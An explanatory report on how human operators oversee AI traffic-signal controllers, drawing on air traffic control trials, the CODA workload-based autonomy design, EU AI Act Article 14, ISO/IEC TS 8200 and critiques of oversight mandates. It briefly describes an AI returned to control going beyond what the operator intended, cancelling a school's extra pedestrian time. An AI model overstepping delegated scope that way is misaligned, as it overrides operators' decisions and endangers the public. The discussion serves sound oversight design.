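The deadline for acting also limits the veto period. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a "last time to decide" used in running power grids, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a queue will block the next junction at 5:10 and a longer green needs four minutes to prevent this, the last time to decide is 5:06. An AI that proposes the longer green at 5:05 can give the operator at most one minute to veto it.

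### Dividing the junctions

The Delft researchers want to avoid making a person check a machine's work at all. In their proposal, the software takes full control of some flights while the controller directs the others to stay in practice. The Maastricht centre is developing a similar system, in which software would handle routine flights.

In the 2024 article's experiment, six Maastricht controllers each managed the same simulated traffic for 90 minutes, with 15 to 30 aircraft in their airspace at a time. The display suggested which flights to delegate, based either on the sector (block of airspace) where a flight entered or on how much it had to climb or descend. Controllers could ignore the suggestions and take back or delegate any flight at any time.

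Most of them largely ignored the suggestions. They often took over a flight, gave it one instruction and delegated it again. Of the flights that changed hands, 43 per cent spent less than a minute with the controller. Controllers directed flights for only 23 per cent of the total flight time but gave 51 per cent of the instructions. This may explain why those who delegated more did not report a lower workload. The software also had limited abilities. It could not give an aircraft a shortcut, for instance, so controllers did this themselves.

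Three controllers rejected a split by sector, two saw some use in it and one gave no opinion. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), a Delft doctoral thesis, reports that controllers in a later, more realistic experiment preferred a split based on how flights affect each other. That split was also slightly more efficient than a simpler one by traffic flow.

The hardest cases are conflicts between a delegated flight and one that the controller is directing. According to de Rooij and colleagues, controllers seem to drop delegated flights from their mental picture of the traffic, so such a conflict can take them by surprise. Roads would have this problem constantly, because every junction sends traffic to its neighbours. In a grid of streets, each junction away from the edge has four neighbours. If an operator runs ten such junctions and AI runs the rest,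 up to 40 stretches of road connect the two groups when the ten are scattered, but only 14 do when they form a two-by-five block.

A geographical split may therefore work better on roads than in the air, especially along a natural boundary such as a river with few bridges. It would also give the operator regular practice. But if the AI times signals better than the operator does, traffic would flow less well in the operator's area, and no published road trial seems to have weighed that loss against the benefit of practice.

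### Shifting authority with workload

The CODA design has three modes and changes the division of work as conditions change. In the first mode, the software only informs the controller. In the second, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In the third, it starts the task itself, notifies the controller and allows a veto. Veyrié and colleagues limit these modes to supporting tasks, such as a reminder to pass on weather information, and leave conflicts to the controller.

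Three ratings determine the mode: how complex the traffic is, how many tasks are pending, and how much support the controller seems to need, judging by signs of fatigue or stress. Each is low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and as predicted for the near future. The software combines the two values into a score:

score = (weight × current rating) + ((1 − weight) × predicted rating)

With equal weights, medium traffic that the software predicts will become heavy scores 2.5. The software uses the highest of the three scores. If that score stays above a threshold for long enough, the software moves up a mode. It moves down when the score has stayed below a lower threshold, and the gap between the thresholds keeps the mode from switching back and forth too often. The software also moves down if the estimate of the controller's state becomes unavailable or unreliable, and it can't enter the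 third mode without a reliable estimate.

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a test of the CODA system with four controllers in Madrid. Their vigilance and situation awareness improved, their stress and fatigue fell, and fewer conflicts occurred at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. With four people, though, the test could have missed even a large change. The prototype also handed over whole flights instead of supporting tasks, and it predicted stress and vigilance less accurately than workload and fatigue.

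In road traffic control, this arrangement gives the AI more authority when the network is busiest, which is often when traffic is least like the AI's training data. The extra authority can still be worthwhile, because an overloaded operator may do no better. In a crisis, a centre could let the AI take over more routine work, such as reports and messages, without letting it make bigger changes to the signals.

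Some railways are exploring a different kind of supervision, described by Mussi and colleagues, in which software reschedules trains by itself. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority. A traffic operator could similarly give buses more weight. Supervising this way takes little time, but it can't correct a single bad decision within the next minute.

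### Handing control back to the AI

Researchers pay much less attention to the return of control than to the takeover, although the return can also go wrong. In the Delft experiment, controllers often waited to hand a flight back until it had almost reached its planned height and had no conflicts left, when little remained to be decided. If an operator hands back a junction in the middle of a jam, the AI has to start in harder conditions.

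The AI may also do more than the operator intended. De Rooij and colleagues point out that when an air traffic controller delegates two aircraft to software to resolve a conflict between them, the software is also allowed to give those aircraft further instructions. Similarly, an operator might return a junction to AI control to clear a queue, and the AI might then cancel the extra pedestrian time the operator had set for a school.

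A cautious return could follow four steps:

1. The operator confirms that the cause of the takeover has gone, for example by comparing the repaired detectors with a camera view.
2. The AI calculates timings without applying them, as the Nashville controllers did before their launch, and the operator looks for strange ones.
3. The operator decides which manual restrictions should stay, and gives each an expiry time.
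4. The AI takes over at the end of a signal cycle, and the operator watches the next few cycles.

This would take perhaps ten minutes for one junction. After a city-wide failure, a centre would have to do it area by area, starting where a mistake would do the least harm.

### Confusion over who is in charge

If an operator thinks the AI is running a junction that is actually on a fixed plan, nobody responds when traffic changes. If the operator adjusts a junction they think is on a fixed plan while the AI is running it, the AI may overwrite the adjustment.

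Shift changes make both mistakes more likely. Suppose an operator caps the speed limit at 40 mph for roadworks and goes home. The next operator sees 40 mph signs on a clear road and assumes the AI has detected something. In Maastricht, the briefing between outgoing and incoming controllers lasts at most a minute or two, so a road operator with a similar briefing could easily miss one cap among dozens of settings.

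The six controllers in the Delft experiment had a good overall sense of how control was divided. Afterwards, each estimated the share of flight time they had delegated, and none was off by more than eight percentage points. That doesn't show that they knew who controlled a particular flight at any given moment, which matters more in an emergency.

The CODA team chose only three modes because more would be harder to tell apart. CODA's display puts each flight in a column for either the controller or the software, and announces every change of mode. Reviewers still complained that "you cannot see what CODA is doing", and suggested a symbol beside every value the software had changed. A map of junctions could similarly show who set the current plan, when they set it, and when it ends.

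### The case for human judgement

Intertraffic's trade article *Why traffic management will always need humans* makes the practitioners' case for keeping human operators. Operators deal with events that no training data covers well, such as a burst water main that floods a junction during the school run. They know which residential streets can't cope with diverted traffic, and they negotiate with the police, bus companies and neighbouring authorities. The public also expects a person to answer for decisions that affect safety.

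The article offers no data, and some of its points are stronger than others. Software could learn that a diversion route floods if somebody recorded it, but better predictions don't settle whose street gets the diverted lorries, because that is a political decision. Anna Jordan, who runs the data company Alchera Technologies, says in Intertraffic's *Can AI fix traffic jams?* that road authorities risk becoming distanced from their own networks as AI advances. An authority that no longer understands its network would struggle to notice that a supplier's system was performing badly.

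These arguments are strongest for decisions that take minutes or hours. They don't show that an operator should correct individual green lights, and frequent correction could make traffic worse. Suppose an AI traffic controller makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are bad. An operator who corrects 60 per cent of the bad decisions but also overrides 2 per cent of the good ones would correct 60 bad decisions and override 198 good ones.

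| | Decisions | Operator changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions | 100 | 60 improved |
| Good decisions | 9,900 | 198 made worse |

If each change matters equally, the operator does more than three times as much harm as good. To break even, the operator would have to override no more than 0.6 per cent of the good decisions. But if an uncorrected bad decision does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the operator's work is worthwhile. It therefore makes sense to reserve human intervention for decisions where an error by the AI would be serious, and to leave routine timings to the AI.

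Even waiting for a person can do harm, as it did when robotaxis waited for remote assistants in the San Francisco power cut.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic.

Whether this covers an AI traffic controller depends on the meaning of "safety component". The 2024 text defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The definition might apply to the systems described earlier as follows.

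| System | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Speed limits that slow drivers before a queue | Probably, because protecting drivers is one of its purposes |
| Detection of stopped vehicles that triggers a lane closure | Probably, for the same reason |
| Signal timing meant only to reduce delay | Unclear |
| Reports that help engineers retime signals later | Probably not |

A supplier of delay-reducing software could argue that the software has no safety function, since a separate conflict monitor prevents conflicting greens. The Act's preamble helps this argument by describing safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for it to function. Software that times the signals looks more like part of the signals' normal operation.

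The second half of the definition supports the opposite conclusion. A badly timed signal at the end of a motorway exit can cause a queue to back up onto the motorway, and a conflict monitor would not prevent that. On this reading, the same product might be high-risk at the exit but not on a quiet side street. The supplier's label should not decide whether it is high-risk, because a system sold to reduce delay can still cause a crash.

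The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and includes clarifications of scope and new deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. An authority buying a system now should ask the supplier to state in writing whether it treats the system as high-risk, and why.

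The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including road traffic, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. As of December 2026, no European traffic management centre has to meet these rules yet. The 2024 text also set a deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems already used by public authorities, and most road operators are public bodies.

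### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. In a traffic management centre, the people responsible would have to be able to:

- understand what the AI traffic controller can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour
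- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, for example by telling a short green caused by light traffic from one caused by a dead detector
- ignore, override or reverse its decisions
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Stopping all traffic would not make a road network safe, so whether a system meets the last requirement depends on its fallback. A button that switches the AI off and starts a good fixed plan would serve the requirement's purpose, but one that leaves 200 junctions on their night timings might not.

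The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't set a maximum time for noticing a fault or a minimum share of faults that people must catch. Staff at a centre could therefore have training, clear displays and a stop button, and still notice most faults too late.

### ISO/IEC TS 8200 and practice in the US and UK

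ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification published in 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how people can observe a system's state, how control passes between a person and the system, what resources the transfer takes, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to test all of this. Its main value for a traffic management centre is that it treats transfer in both directions as a process to design and test. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and because it applies to AI in general, the centre would have to choose its own time limits.

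The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. US rules affect AI traffic controllers mainly through equipment requirements, such as the mandatory flasher at every signal. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office asked federal agencies to provide human oversight for high-impact uses of AI, but states, counties and cities run most American traffic signals.

In England, the Traffic Management Act 2004 requires local traffic authorities to keep traffic moving and to appoint a traffic manager. This gives the public somebody to hold responsible, but the duty doesn't depend on how quickly that person could notice a faulty signal. At National Highways, people check the images when AI detects drivers who seem to be using a phone or not wearing a seat belt. Its research director, Joanna White, told Intertraffic that a person must still check that the information is correct.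 This is much easier than supervising signals, because people don't have to review a photograph immediately.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies like these and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because they give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems and let them blame the person overseeing the system when something goes wrong.

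Much of the evidence on handovers supports the first part of this argument. Under Article 14, people should stay aware of over-reliance and detect faults, but the Volvo and complacency experiments found that people can fail at both. The Tempe crash supports the second part, because investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause even though Uber had removed other protections.

One reply is that Article 14 puts duties on the suppliers of AI systems as well as on the people who oversee them, and that the Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and tested. Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable, but argues that institutions can be designed to expect this, much as democracies put checks on officials. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts,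 self-control and suitable intentions. An operator with a working override and an independent camera view meets more of these conditions than one who sees only the AI's own data.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that people in the loop may serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as keeping a service going when the machine fails. An operator who never catches a wrong green light could still be essential in a power cut. This is a reason to have operators, but not to rely on them to catch errors.

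In road traffic, the strength of Green's objection depends on how quickly an error causes harm. No operator can reliably correct a wrong speed limit before the next car reaches it, so a legal duty of oversight adds little protection. When a queue takes 15 minutes to reach the next junction, a trained operator with good information has a realistic chance of acting in time. Green would require public bodies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt a system. A traffic management centre could collect such evidence.

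### How a centre could show that its oversight works

**Detection time** is the time from the start of a fault until an operator recognises it. The centre has to establish the start from technical records, because an operator's log shows only when somebody wrote the fault down. The centre should also report the share of faults that operators recognised within the time budget. If operators notice nine faults after two minutes each and never notice the tenth, the average detection time is two minutes, but it leaves out the most important fault.

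**Unannounced drills** test whether operators catch faults they don't expect. The centre could feed a simulated fault into the displays while the real signals run normally, with a supervisor ready to end the drill if a real incident occurs. Drills should take place both at the end of quiet night shifts and during busy evenings. They should cover the whole takeover, including finding the cause and returning control to the AI.

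A few successes prove little. If operators miss a share m of faults, the chance that they catch all of n independent drills is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With 20 drills and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, since operators with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record. The centre would need 59 drills without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is no more than 5 per cent. At one drill a week, that would take more than a year. Even then the result may be too favourable, because weekly drills make faults more frequent than they are in normal operation, and so easier to notice.

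**The effect of interventions** is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The centre can record the traffic at the moment of each override and simulate both the operator's choice and the AI's. It can then sort the overrides into those that helped, those that harmed and those that made no difference. The simulation should use cameras or other data that the AI doesn't rely on, or it will repeat the AI's mistakes. The centre also needs to review a random sample of decisions that nobody changed, to estimate how many errors operators missed.
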